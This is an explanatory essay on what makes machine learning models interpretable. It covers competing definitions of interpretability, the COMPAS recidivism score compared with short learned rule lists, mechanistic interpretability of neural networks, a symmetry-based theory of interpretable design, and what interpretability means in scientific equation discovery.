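# What makes a machine learning model interpretable, and how expert knowledge shapes its design

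## What separates an interpretable model from an opaque one?

An interpretable machine learning model is one whose workings a person can follow from input to output. An opaque model, or black box, is one that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Researchers have written about the difference since at least the early 1990s. Much of the recent argument is about models that predict whether a person accused of a crime will reoffend.

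### The basic vocabulary

A model is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a probability of rearrest or a yes or no. These facts, such as age or the number of earlier offences, are the model's features. The label is the outcome the model has to predict. An algorithm is the procedure that produces the model from past cases with known outcomes, and running it is called training. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* defines the terms in roughly this way for forecasts of recidivism, or reoffending, but Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, reserves "model" for a whole family of functions and calls the finished function a predictor.

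Most models contain parameters, numbers that the algorithm adjusts during training until the outputs fit the past cases well. Training accuracy is the share of those cases that the model gets right. It tends to overstate how well the model will do on new cases, because a function with enough parameters can fit even chance patterns in one set of records. Researchers therefore hold some cases back and report test accuracy, the share of the held-back cases that the model gets right. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the records into ten parts, hold back each part in turn and average the ten results.

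Five kinds of model come up again and again.

- A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products: score = w₁ × age + w₂ × prior offences, and so on. Anyone who has the weights can see how far one more offence moves the score. Logistic regression is a linear model whose total converts into a probability.
- A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features. A case starts at the top, takes one branch at each test, and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction.
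- A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules. The first rule that fits the case settles the output, and a default covers any case that no rule fits.
- An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve: score = f₁(age) + f₂(prior offences), and so on. Risk can then fall steeply with age among the young and hardly at all after fifty, and a reader can inspect each curve separately.
- A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Large networks have millions of weights or more, few of which mean anything alone. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, credit them with an advantage on raw data such as images and sound, where a single pixel is no use by itself.

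Whether people can follow a model depends on its size as well as its type. A reader who easily follows a decision tree with five conditions may be unable to follow one with 200.

### Complexity and secrecy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Either condition can hold without the other. A deep neural network is too complicated to understand even if its developer publishes every weight, whereas a proprietary model that adds five terms is opaque to outsiders only until the company publishes it.

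Whether a model is opaque also depends on who is reading it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which lists three sources of opacity: intentional concealment, a mismatch with human reasoning, and technical illiteracy. Technical illiteracy means that the user lacks the training to read the model, so a published logistic regression can be clear to an analyst but opaque to the judge who relies on it.

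The source of a model's opacity matters because people who use the model to make decisions may have reasons to blur the distinction between sources. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that technical opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, and that outsiders should not take claims of opacity at face value. Even if a model is complicated, its owner can disclose its objective and training data, and outsiders can learn a good deal from both.

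### An explanation is a second model

One response to opacity is to build a model that people can follow. The other is to keep the opaque model and explain its outputs afterward, commonly with a second, simpler model that imitates them. Rudin objects to the second approach because an imperfect imitation sometimes misdescribes the original. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the imitation gives the wrong account of about 100 out of 1,000 defendants, without showing which ones. If they always agreed, the court could discard the original and use the imitation.

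Two models can give similar outputs without relying on the same features. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a risk score with a secret formula that many American courts use. Its journalists fitted a regression to the scores, found a large coefficient on race, and concluded that race raised a defendant's score even after allowing for age and criminal record. Their regression assumed that the score changes with age along a straight line. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, plotted scores against age and found a bend. They estimated the age curve, subtracted it, and tried to predict the remainder with and without race among the features. With their most accurate method, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it, on a raw score that spans several points. They inferred that COMPAS depends on race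 weakly at most, once age and criminal history are known. This is also a hypothesis, because their models left much of the score unexplained and only the company that makes COMPAS can check either analysis against the formula.

Leblanc thinks the opposition between interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations is overdone. Even a fully legible model leaves things out. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four datasets that look nothing alike on a graph yet yield almost the same regression line, so a reader of the line alone cannot tell which data produced it. After-the-fact methods can add information, such as which training cases influenced a model most. This seems right, but Rudin's objection still applies to secret or incomprehensible models, because people cannot check an explanation against such a model as they can with an interpretable one.

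### Three rules against COMPAS

Developers built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in the United States in the 1990s, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Its owner is equivant, formerly Northpointe. COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions, such as how many of a defendant's friends take illegal drugs, to produce a score from 1 to 10, where 1–4 is low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. The score is still in use; *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines its use in a New Mexico jail.

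Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a transparent model could do the same job. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the rule list that minimises

training error + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.005, the setting they used for this problem, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. The search is computationally hard, but on these data it finished in under a minute. The data were ProPublica's records of people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. One of the resulting lists runs as follows:

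1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

For everyone else, predict no arrest.

A hypothetical 22-year-old man with two prior offences does not meet the age condition in rule 1 but does meet the conditions in rule 2, so the model predicts arrest without reaching rule 3. A 45-year-old woman with three prior offences does not meet the age conditions in the first two rules, and rule 3 requires more than three offences, so the default prediction of no arrest applies. One more prior offence would change her prediction to arrest. Working through the rules by hand also reveals predictions that people may object to, such as arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but no arrest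 for a 19-year-old woman with three.

Angelino and colleagues compared such lists with COMPAS on 6,907 records by ten-fold cross-validation, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Their lists had slightly different age bands from the one above, and some had a fourth rule. The lists averaged 66.5% test accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, but results varied by nearly two points between folds, so the gap doesn't show that either method is more accurate. Both methods wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

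COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret. Experts designed it from surveys and criminological theory rather than with machine learning, and Rudin points out that, going by its documentation, it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The company's guide for practitioners prints a formula for the violent-crime score, but with the letter w in place of every weight. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company describes the model as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features.

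Later work has qualified this comparison. Rudin's table compares the rule list with COMPAS's "130+ factors", a count that the company, equivant, rejects. Its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study that had also matched COMPAS with a very small model, states that most of the 137 items assess needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin and her co-authors have since agreed that the violent-crime score uses at most 26 of the items. The two sides are counting different things. The printed formula has five terms (two ages and three subscales), and the 26 items feed into the subscales. The company also objected that the small model in the 2018 study had probably been tested on the data used to build it. That objection does not apply to the CORELS result, which was cross-validated, though all the records came from one county.

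Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. The mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The rate is 46% in the sample that Angelino and colleagues drew from the same file. Correcting the mistake barely changed COMPAS's accuracy or its rates of false positives and false negatives, but Barenstein did not recalculate these figures for the rule list. The corrected reoffending rate also makes the accuracy figures less impressive, because predicting "no arrest" for everybody would be right about 64% of the time.

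Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, point to the same weakness in yes-or-no accuracy. On Broward data they obtained 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a plain logistic regression on five facts about each defendant, which independently supports the CORELS finding. They then measured ranking accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. On records from a different risk instrument, adding ten risk factors improved the ranking but left yes-or-no accuracy almost unchanged. Three rules and COMPAS could therefore tie on yes-or-no accuracy and still differ in how well they rank people by risk. But the model that gained from the extra factors was again a logistic regression, so the result is stronger evidence against using very few features than against interpretability. Together, these studies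 show only that, for yes-or-no predictions in one county, the secret score had no measurable advantage over a model short enough to memorise.

### From parole points to learned rules

People could follow the first statistical models of reoffending because people had made them by hand. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports that research on predicting reoffending goes back almost a hundred years. Rudin traces scoring systems back at least to the criminologist Ernest Burgess, whose 1928 model gave prisoners points towards a predicted parole violation for being, among other things, a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A model can be perfectly legible and still rest on prejudice, though legibility at least lets a reader find the prejudice.

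In the 1970s, programmers wrote expert systems by hand, encoding specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Algorithms such as CART, published in 1984, then learned decision trees from data. They chose one split at a time without reconsidering earlier choices, which often made the trees far larger than the problem needed. CORELS and related methods came later and aim to produce models that look handmade, although an algorithm picks the features and thresholds. COMPAS is known as a machine learning scandal, but it comes from the tradition of handmade models.

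### Why people want to follow a model

One reason to want an interpretable model is to be able to check it. In the Broward records, Rudin and her co-authors found people with long or serious criminal histories who had the lowest possible COMPAS score. Wrong inputs or a faulty calculation might explain this, but nobody outside the company can tell which without the formula.

A second is to correct mistakes in the data. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, as Rudin supposes, and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error about 73% of the time. The figure is about 25% for the 28 entries that can affect the violent-crime score (26 items and two ages), and about 3% for the three facts in the rule list. The company's objection to the larger count therefore weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Openness doesn't guarantee correct scores, however. Angelino and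 colleagues note that courts have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors.

People also want to contest results, and they need more than the inputs to do so. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that a sentencing judge's use of COMPAS violated due process, partly because its secrecy prevented him from testing its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts its reasoning that Loomis could verify his own answers to the questionnaire. The court did require that judges be warned that the company withholds how it weighs the factors, one of several cautions set out in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). Glenn Rodríguez's case suggests that the right to verify answers may be of little use. A parole board denied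 him parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score, and he later found the wrong entry on his form. He could not show that the entry had changed his score because he did not have the weights. Under the rule list, a 45-year-old defendant whose file wrongly shows four prior offences instead of three could demonstrate the error's effect in one line.

Rudin and colleagues stress that an interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to.

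The last reason is to learn about the world that the data describe. Angelino and colleagues gave CORELS race as an available feature, and none of the best rule lists used it. Yet the lists reproduced COMPAS's uneven errors between Black and white defendants. Since the lists contain only age, sex and prior offences, the researchers could look for a cause in those features. They found that Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 against 2.6. Because the lists only predict and are not causal models, as the researchers note, a court cannot learn from a rule about prior offences what would make anyone less likely to reoffend.

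## What do the main definitions of interpretability require?

Understanding a model can mean working through its arithmetic by hand or just knowing what each of its parts stands for, and some models allow only one of these. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas. Researchers have since proposed more exact definitions but have not settled on one. They even disagree about whether interpretability is a property of the model alone, of the model together with a particular reader, or of how people use the model.

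The differences are easier to see in three imaginary models that all predict rearrest from the same named features, such as age and number of prior offences.

- A five-item score adds a few points for each of five facts that apply to the defendant and converts the total into a risk.
- A decision tree with 1,000 leaves contains 999 yes-or-no tests. If the tree is balanced, each case goes through about ten of them.
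- A neural network has a million parameters, spread over several layers.

None of the works below compares these three models, so the verdicts on them are inferences from the wording of each definition.

### Working through the calculations

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean the opposite of opacity and considers it at three levels: the whole model, its individual parts, and its training algorithm.

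A model as a whole is transparent if it has simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Anyone can add up five items, but a fully connected network with a million weights requires about a million multiplications for each prediction, which would take nearly twelve days at one per second without a break. One could show that a model lacks simulatability by giving people the model and a new case and finding that they can't work out its output in the time allowed.

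It is harder to say whether the tree is simulatable. Lipton points out that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the path from the root to a leaf, so simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on total size and the other on the work needed for one prediction. A person can work through the ten tests for one prediction in a minute or so, but nobody can hold 999 tests in mind at once, as Lipton's strictest version of simulatability would require.

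Simulatability depends on the person as well as the model, since "reasonable time" depends on who is doing the work. Lipton expects the ambiguity to span only several orders of magnitude, given the limits of human cognition. Even that range matters, because a great many trees would pass a limit of 10,000 steps but fail a limit of 10. Size can also matter more than model type. In Lipton's view, a deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many features could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

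Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For instance, a node in a medical decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure above 150. A model with even one inexplicable part is not decomposable, so even a small model fails if its features are anonymous or heavily engineered. The thousand-leaf tree is decomposable because each of its tests is a plain statement about age or criminal record, but the network is not, since hardly any of its weights mean anything on their own.

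Lipton warns against trusting explanations of a model's individual parts too readily. A reader can know which feature a weight multiplies and still misinterpret the weight. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is probably because frail people get vaccinated more often, so vaccination stands in for frailty when no other feature records it.

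Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that modern deep learning offered no such guarantee. The five-item score has this property if its points come from a method with a comparable proof, but the parole points that experts once set by hand had no training algorithm to examine. The tree-growing algorithm CART is a middle case because its steps are easy to state but do not guarantee the best tree. Lipton adds that people have none of these forms of transparency. The process people use to explain a decision may be quite separate from the one they used to make it.

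### What a person learns

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from the dictionary and defines interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it "in understandable terms". Interpretability therefore depends on both the system and its audience, and experiments can test whether a given system has it. An experimenter could show people an explanation and a new input, then ask them to predict the model's output or say what would have to change for the output to be different. If they can't do either, the explanation was not in terms they could understand.

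Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition doesn't require the understandable terms to describe the model's own calculations. Ideally, they would evaluate an explanation the same way whether it is the model itself or comes from a separate method. An opaque network with a good after-the-fact explanation could therefore count as interpretable, which Rudin would reject. The definition also leaves largely open what it means to "explain", and they acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. It is more useful for guiding experiments than for judging a model by inspection alone.

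They do say what could make one audience's needs differ from another's. One audience may need global interpretability, which means knowing which patterns a model follows in general, while another may need local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision. The thousand-leaf tree gives a defendant a good local explanation, a list of about ten tests and their results, but it is of very little use to a legislator who wants to know how the tree treats young people in general. Time also matters, since a clinician at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on it.

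Doshi-Velez and Kim also think that some systems don't need to be interpretable, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that they work. One of their examples is the software that sorts mail by postal code. They think the need for interpretability arises when designers can't write everything they care about into the problem the model solves, which they call incompleteness. This is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but nobody can list in advance every way in which a lending model might discriminate.

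In *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define interpretable machine learning as using models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". This definition focuses less on the model itself and treats interpretable machine learning as an activity, which can go wrong in three ways.

A model may describe the world poorly. Such a model lacks what Murdoch and colleagues call predictive accuracy, which requires more than good average performance. Errors should not be concentrated in one group of cases, and the model should not change dramatically when researchers train it on slightly less data. A large decision tree may fail this stability requirement, because a different split near the top can change all the tests beneath it.

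An interpretation may also misdescribe the model. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. It is usually high for simple models, which people can read directly, and harder to achieve for deep networks, which store relationships between variables in ways that are not obvious.

A correct interpretation may still be useless to the people who receive it. Murdoch and colleagues call an interpretation relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, but their interpretations should be consistent with one another.

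This definition requires predictive accuracy, which Lipton's forms of transparency do not. A five-item score with points chosen at random is perfectly simulatable, but a reader would learn nothing true about reoffending from it. The three-rule list from Broward County is right about two-thirds of the time, so a reader may also learn less about reoffending from it than its clarity suggests. Murdoch and colleagues use a narrower term, model-based interpretability, for building models "that readily provide insight into the relationships they have learned".

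### Limits on the form of the model

Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, because interpretability depends on the field. In Rudin's account, an interpretable model usually has a form restricted so that the model is either useful to someone or consistent with what specialists know about the structure of their field, such as monotonicity, additivity, causality or the laws of physics. For example, a criminologist might insist that predicted risk never falls as the number of prior offences rises.

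The two halves of this definition require different evidence. A model's usefulness depends on the person using it, while its obedience to a known structure depends on the model and the field and can be checked without an experiment on readers. A single counterexample is enough to show that a model violates the structure. For example, a model is not monotonic in prior offences if it gives a defendant with four a lower risk than an otherwise identical defendant with three.

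The five-item score easily meets the definition. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two. She therefore treats sparsity as a useful measure for tables of meaningful features, though not for every field. A tree with 1,000 leaves has a restricted form because it can only split cases by yes-or-no tests, but it's doubtful that the restriction still helps anyone at that size.

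Rudin's wording is loose enough that the network can count as both interpretable and a black box. If its designers force its output to rise with prior offences, it obeys a known structure, but people still can't follow it. Rudin deals with such cases by placing models on a spectrum, from fully transparent models, in which people understand how all the variables jointly relate to each other, to models "lightly constrained in model form", such as this network. Interpretability then comes in degrees, and someone who calls a model interpretable in Rudin's sense still has to say which constraint they mean.

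### Reverse-engineering a trained network

Many researchers now use "interpretability" for work on networks that nobody designed to be understood. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the term mechanistic interpretability for the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by examining its internals, much as an engineer might take apart a program without its source code. A typical finding is a circuit, a group of connected components that carry out some task. In this sense, a network can become interpretable without any change to its weights, because interpretability depends on whether researchers have discovered its mechanism.

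Researchers can easily claim such knowledge too early. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three grades of evidence, using the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Researchers may find that they can predict refusals from one layer's activations, the values its units take for a given input. This shows that the layer contains information about refusal, but the network may not use it. If replacing those activations makes refusals more or less frequent, this shows that the intervention has an effect on the prompts they tried. Researchers need still stronger evidence to claim that the model would have refused a particular prompt if its activations had been different. They also need stronger evidence to claim that they have found *the* mechanism, because other circuits may be able to do the same job.

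In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as asserting more than the method had established. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't think it shows that the findings are unreliable. A proposed mechanism is wrong, or at least incomplete, if it stops predicting the network's behaviour on new kinds of input, and they cite circuits that have failed in this way.

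In 2026, laboratories used the word "interpretability" both for studying finished networks and for designing new ones. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) covers examples of both. Researchers at Anthropic published a method that describes the activations of a trained language model in ordinary sentences. Guide Labs called its language model Steerling-8B "inherently interpretable" because its internal representations are organised into concepts from the start. In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI had taken an approach between the two, training language models in which most weights are zero so that the circuits would be easier to trace.

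Some researchers have also lowered their ambitions for reverse-engineering. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift to "pragmatic interpretability", which Neel Nanda and co-workers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. Nanda's group would judge methods by their success at measurable tasks relevant to an ultimate goal, instead of by how fully they explain the network. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is weak evidence of success in other settings unless it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere.

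### Deriving interpretability from symmetries

Barbiero and colleagues think that nobody can derive how to build a model from the informal definitions. They propose starting from premises about what a particular user understands and turning each premise into a symmetry, which is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged. For example, rotating a ball leaves its shape unchanged. Their running example is a model that uses the concepts of roundness and size to decide whether an object is an apple.

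Their first premise is that a concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. If the user judges an enlarged apple to be bigger than the original, the model's score for size must also rise. Formally, if *h*(*z*) is the user's score for object *z* and *c*(*z*) is the model's, then *c*(*z*′) > *c*(*z*) whenever *h*(*z*′) > *h*(*z*). Only the order matters, so the model's scores can be on any scale. One pair of objects ranked in the wrong order is enough to show a violation.

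The second premise is that outputs depend only on the shared concepts. Turning an apple upside down doesn't change its roundness or size, so a model that uses only those two concepts must give the same answer for the apple either way up. In general, *f*(*z*′) = *f*(*z*) whenever every concept has the same score for *z*′ as for *z*.

The third premise limits how the model combines the concepts. The combination has to be of a kind that the user can reason about. For a user who thinks in straight lines, the condition is that the output at any point equals the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side:

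*f*(*c*) = ½ [*f*(*c* + δ) + *f*(*c* − δ)].

The function *f*(*c*) = *c* satisfies this premise, but *f*(*c*) = *c*² does not, because the average on the right-hand side is *c*² + δ². A model can satisfy this premise and violate the previous one. Suppose the model uses one straight line for red apples and a different one for green apples, and colour is not among the shared concepts. Its output is linear in roundness for any given colour, but it depends on colour as well as roundness and size.

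Each symmetry becomes a constraint, which designers can impose in either of two ways. They can add penalties for violations to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ₁ × (concepts ranked wrongly) + λ₂ × (dependence on anything else) + λ₃ × (departure from the permitted form).

This has the same form as the CORELS objective, which adds a penalty for each rule. The alternative is an architecture that cannot violate the constraint, such as one that computes the output from the concept scores alone. In experiments by Barbiero and colleagues, symmetries imposed by a penalty held only approximately and only on data like the training data, whereas symmetries built into the architecture held for all inputs.

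Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) had proposed an earlier form of the theory in January, in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. It had four symmetries, expressed in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, whereas the June 2026 paper uses mathematics from mechanics. The first symmetry requires that a user can predict the model's output. Translating a case into the user's terms and letting the user predict the answer has to give the same result as running the model and translating its output. They considered this essential but not enough, partly because nobody can check it case by case. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values. The other three symmetries make the check manageable. They require that the model discards information irrelevant to the task, that its concepts keep their meaning in translation,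 and that its form is one the user can reason about.

The June version keeps the requirements on meaning and form, but no longer lists the user's ability to predict or the discarding of irrelevant information as separate requirements. Dependence on shared concepts alone is now a premise, whereas in January it followed from the other conditions. Users may also now start from different premises and arrive at different theories, which Barbiero and colleagues compare to how different postulates produce different geometries.

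In both versions, a model is interpretable only relative to a specified user. In the January paper's example, a student can reason only about linear models and a researcher can also handle quadratic ones, so a quadratic model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student. But the change affects what counts as evidence. According to a later revision of the June paper, once the premises are fixed, one can establish by mathematics or measurement whether a model satisfies them, without a study of users. Doshi-Velez and Kim would presumably reply that such a result is only as reliable as the evidence that the premises describe real people.

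### Objections to the symmetry theory

Joshi and colleagues raised two objections to the theory in February 2026. They found it unclear how violating a symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. They also feared a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only for structure that fits human concepts and may overlook other structure that affects what the model does. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised and the difference appears only near a magnet.

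Barbiero and colleagues do not respond to Joshi and colleagues directly, but experiments in their later revision partly answer the objection about failures. They made increasingly red copies of an image and asked Moondream2 and Qwen2, two models that handle both pictures and text, which of two copies was redder. The answer could depend on which copy was on the left. Since researchers use such models to label training images with concepts, a violation of shared meaning can put false labels into another model's training data. Barbiero and colleagues fixed the fault in Moondream2 without retraining it by matching each image to the most similar of several reference images that they had already sorted by redness. The resulting order was perfect.

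Another experiment concerns the premise that outputs depend only on shared concepts. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories. One model chose each word using only 623 concepts, while another also had an unrestricted residual, an added part that could use any other information in the text. Changing a concept by hand affected the second model's output only about a third as much as the first's. Someone trying to correct the second model through its concepts would therefore have much less control than its design suggests. Joshi and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence linking a violated premise to a failure.

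The streetlight objection has no comparable answer. Barbiero and colleagues list as an open problem whether their premises cover everything interpretability requires. Their preferred design includes a residual that cannot influence how the concept-based part learns. The residual lets structure outside the human vocabulary contribute to predictions, but people cannot read that structure. The best hope may be to expand the vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues mention research in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had found inside a chess-playing network. The theory allows a user to add a new concept and derive the constraints again, but it offers no method for discovering which concept is missing.

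### Verdicts on the three models

| Definition | What has the property | Five-item score | Tree with 1,000 leaves | Network with a million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A model and a person | Yes | For one case, but not as a whole | No |
| Decomposability | The parts of a model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | A training procedure | Depends on how the points were set | Partly | No |
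| Understandable terms | A system and a person | Very likely | Likely for one case | Unknown without an experiment |
| Relevant knowledge | An audience's use of a model | If it predicts well | If it predicts well and is stable | Possibly, with a separate method |
| Constrained form | A model in its field | Yes | Doubtful | No, or slightly if monotonic |
| Mechanistic | What people know about a model | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Only after successful reverse-engineering |
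| Symmetries | A model and a named user | Yes, if the user shares the items' meaning | Not for most users | No |

The definitions differ most on whether the tree is interpretable, mainly because people use it to answer different questions. A defendant who wants to know the reason for a prediction can read the ten or so tests on one path. An auditor may want to know whether the tree ever rates an older defendant as riskier than a younger one with the same record, and would have to compare hundreds of leaves to find out. Decomposability and the mechanistic sense set no limit on size, so the tree meets both, even though this doesn't help the auditor.

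Whether the tree is interpretable under the symmetry theory is less clear than the table suggests. Barbiero and colleagues clearly mean to exclude models that are too big for the user, and they note that a tree able to represent any function would have to be deeper than a human can inspect. But their equations for the premise about form don't limit size by themselves. A weighted sum of 5,000 concepts satisfies the averaging condition just as well as a sum of five. The user has to add a limit on size, and Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as one option among several.

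For the network, the definitions differ mainly on whether understanding may come from outside the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a separate explanation if people understand it, and Murdoch and colleagues accept one if it is also accurate and relevant. The mechanistic sense requires an account of the actual computation, which researchers may work out after training. Lipton's forms of transparency, Rudin's definition and the symmetry theory all require something of the model or its training. The network could satisfy two of the three symmetry premises, because it uses the same named features as the score and its output depends on nothing else. It fails the third because no user can reason about how it combines those features.

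Even the five-item score does not always pass unconditionally. In their later revision, Barbiero and colleagues mark both decision trees and logistic regression, a close relative of such scores, as failing all three symmetries. This is stricter than the January paper, which ruled out trees only on inputs such as single pixels. Their reason is that using these models assumes the inputs are concepts the user shares, but nothing in the models' design guarantees this. The marks are therefore better read as showing that this guarantee is missing than as showing that every such model fails.

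The guarantee can matter in a courtroom. Suppose one item on a form is "prior offences". The clerk who fills in the form counts arrests, but the judge who reads the score thinks of convictions. The judge can easily add up the points, and every item has an intuitive explanation, so the score is simulatable and arguably decomposable. But a defendant with five arrests and no convictions ranks above one with two arrests that both led to convictions, the opposite of how the judge would have ranked them.

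## Can one definition of interpretability serve every field?

Rudin doubts that any one definition of interpretability can serve every field. Even a clerk and a judge in the same court can disagree about one item on a form, and people in different fields share less vocabulary than they do. A list of three rules suits a table of ages and offences, but for more complex fields Rudin suggests models that compare a new case with earlier ones.

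Other researchers think a general definition is possible if it includes the user as a variable. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) cites one that Muggleton and co-workers proposed in 2018. It defines the comprehensibility of a program, such as a set of rules, for a group of people as the average accuracy with which they classify new cases using the program, after they have studied it briefly and can no longer see it. The same definition applies to statisticians and jurors, though their scores may differ.

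The symmetry theory takes the same approach. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) considers the objection that no universal mathematical definition can exist because interpretability depends on the user and the task. It answers that three of its four symmetries already refer to a human, so the mathematics can stay the same when the human changes. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly requires that the user and the model reach the same results from the same input, given a translation between their terms. It presents older informal definitions as special cases of this one, but notes that Miller's definition puts more emphasis on understanding the cause of a decision. This difference matters because people can reproduce a model's answers without knowing why they should be right.

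### One formula in two fields

A thought experiment by Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, makes the problem concrete. An engineer fixes a beam at one end, applies a force *F* to the free end, and records how far that end moves, *u*. Software that looks for short formulas then fits

*u* = *aF* − *bF*²,

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers.

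A structural engineer recognises both terms. The first is ordinary elasticity, in which twice the force produces twice the movement. The second represents stiffening as the beam changes shape, so each extra unit of force moves the end less than the one before. The slope of the curve, *a* − 2*bF*, reaches zero at *F* = *a*/(2*b*), and beyond that point the formula predicts that pushing harder moves the end back. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.05, the movement peaks at 20 when the force is 20, then falls to 15 at a force of 30 and to zero at 40. The engineer knows that pushing harder on a beam doesn't straighten it, and so trusts the formula only for smaller forces.

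Now suppose *F* is the number of hours a student studies for a test and *u* is the student's result relative to the average. The arithmetic is the same, so the result peaks at 20 hours, and 40 hours of study are no better than none. But it is no longer clear what the two terms represent, or whether the downturn is real. Students who study for 40 hours may do worse because they are exhausted, or because struggling students study longest. Or the curve may turn down only because a formula with a negative *F*² term has to turn down somewhere. A psychologist might recognise diminishing returns in the second term, but many curves have diminishing returns, and no law of learning predicts this particular one.

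The arithmetic is equally easy for a person in both cases. Anyone with the formula also gets the same results as the model, so the beam and the test would both seem to satisfy the definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, unless the translation has to convey what each term means physically. Rowan and Doostan think scientists need that meaning. A machine learning researcher who asks why *u* starts to fall may be satisfied to hear that *F* has passed *a*/2*b*, but a scientist wants to know what happens in the beam, or in the student, to make it fall.

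### Sparsity, transparency and mechanism

Rowan and Doostan find three ideas behind the word "interpretable" in research on software that discovers equations from data.

- Sparsity means that the equation is compact and uses familiar functions.
- Transparency means that an analyst can look at the equation and easily tell how it behaves over a wide range of inputs.
- Mechanism means that people understand the physical meaning of the equation.

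Rowan and Doostan classified 16 earlier papers. All 16 associated interpretability with sparsity, 8 with transparency and only 2 with mechanism. The counts are approximate, because few of the papers define interpretability and Rowan and Doostan had to infer most of the meanings from context. They also note a hint of mechanism in a third paper, which their table doesn't count. But the imbalance is far too large for a few reclassifications to remove it.

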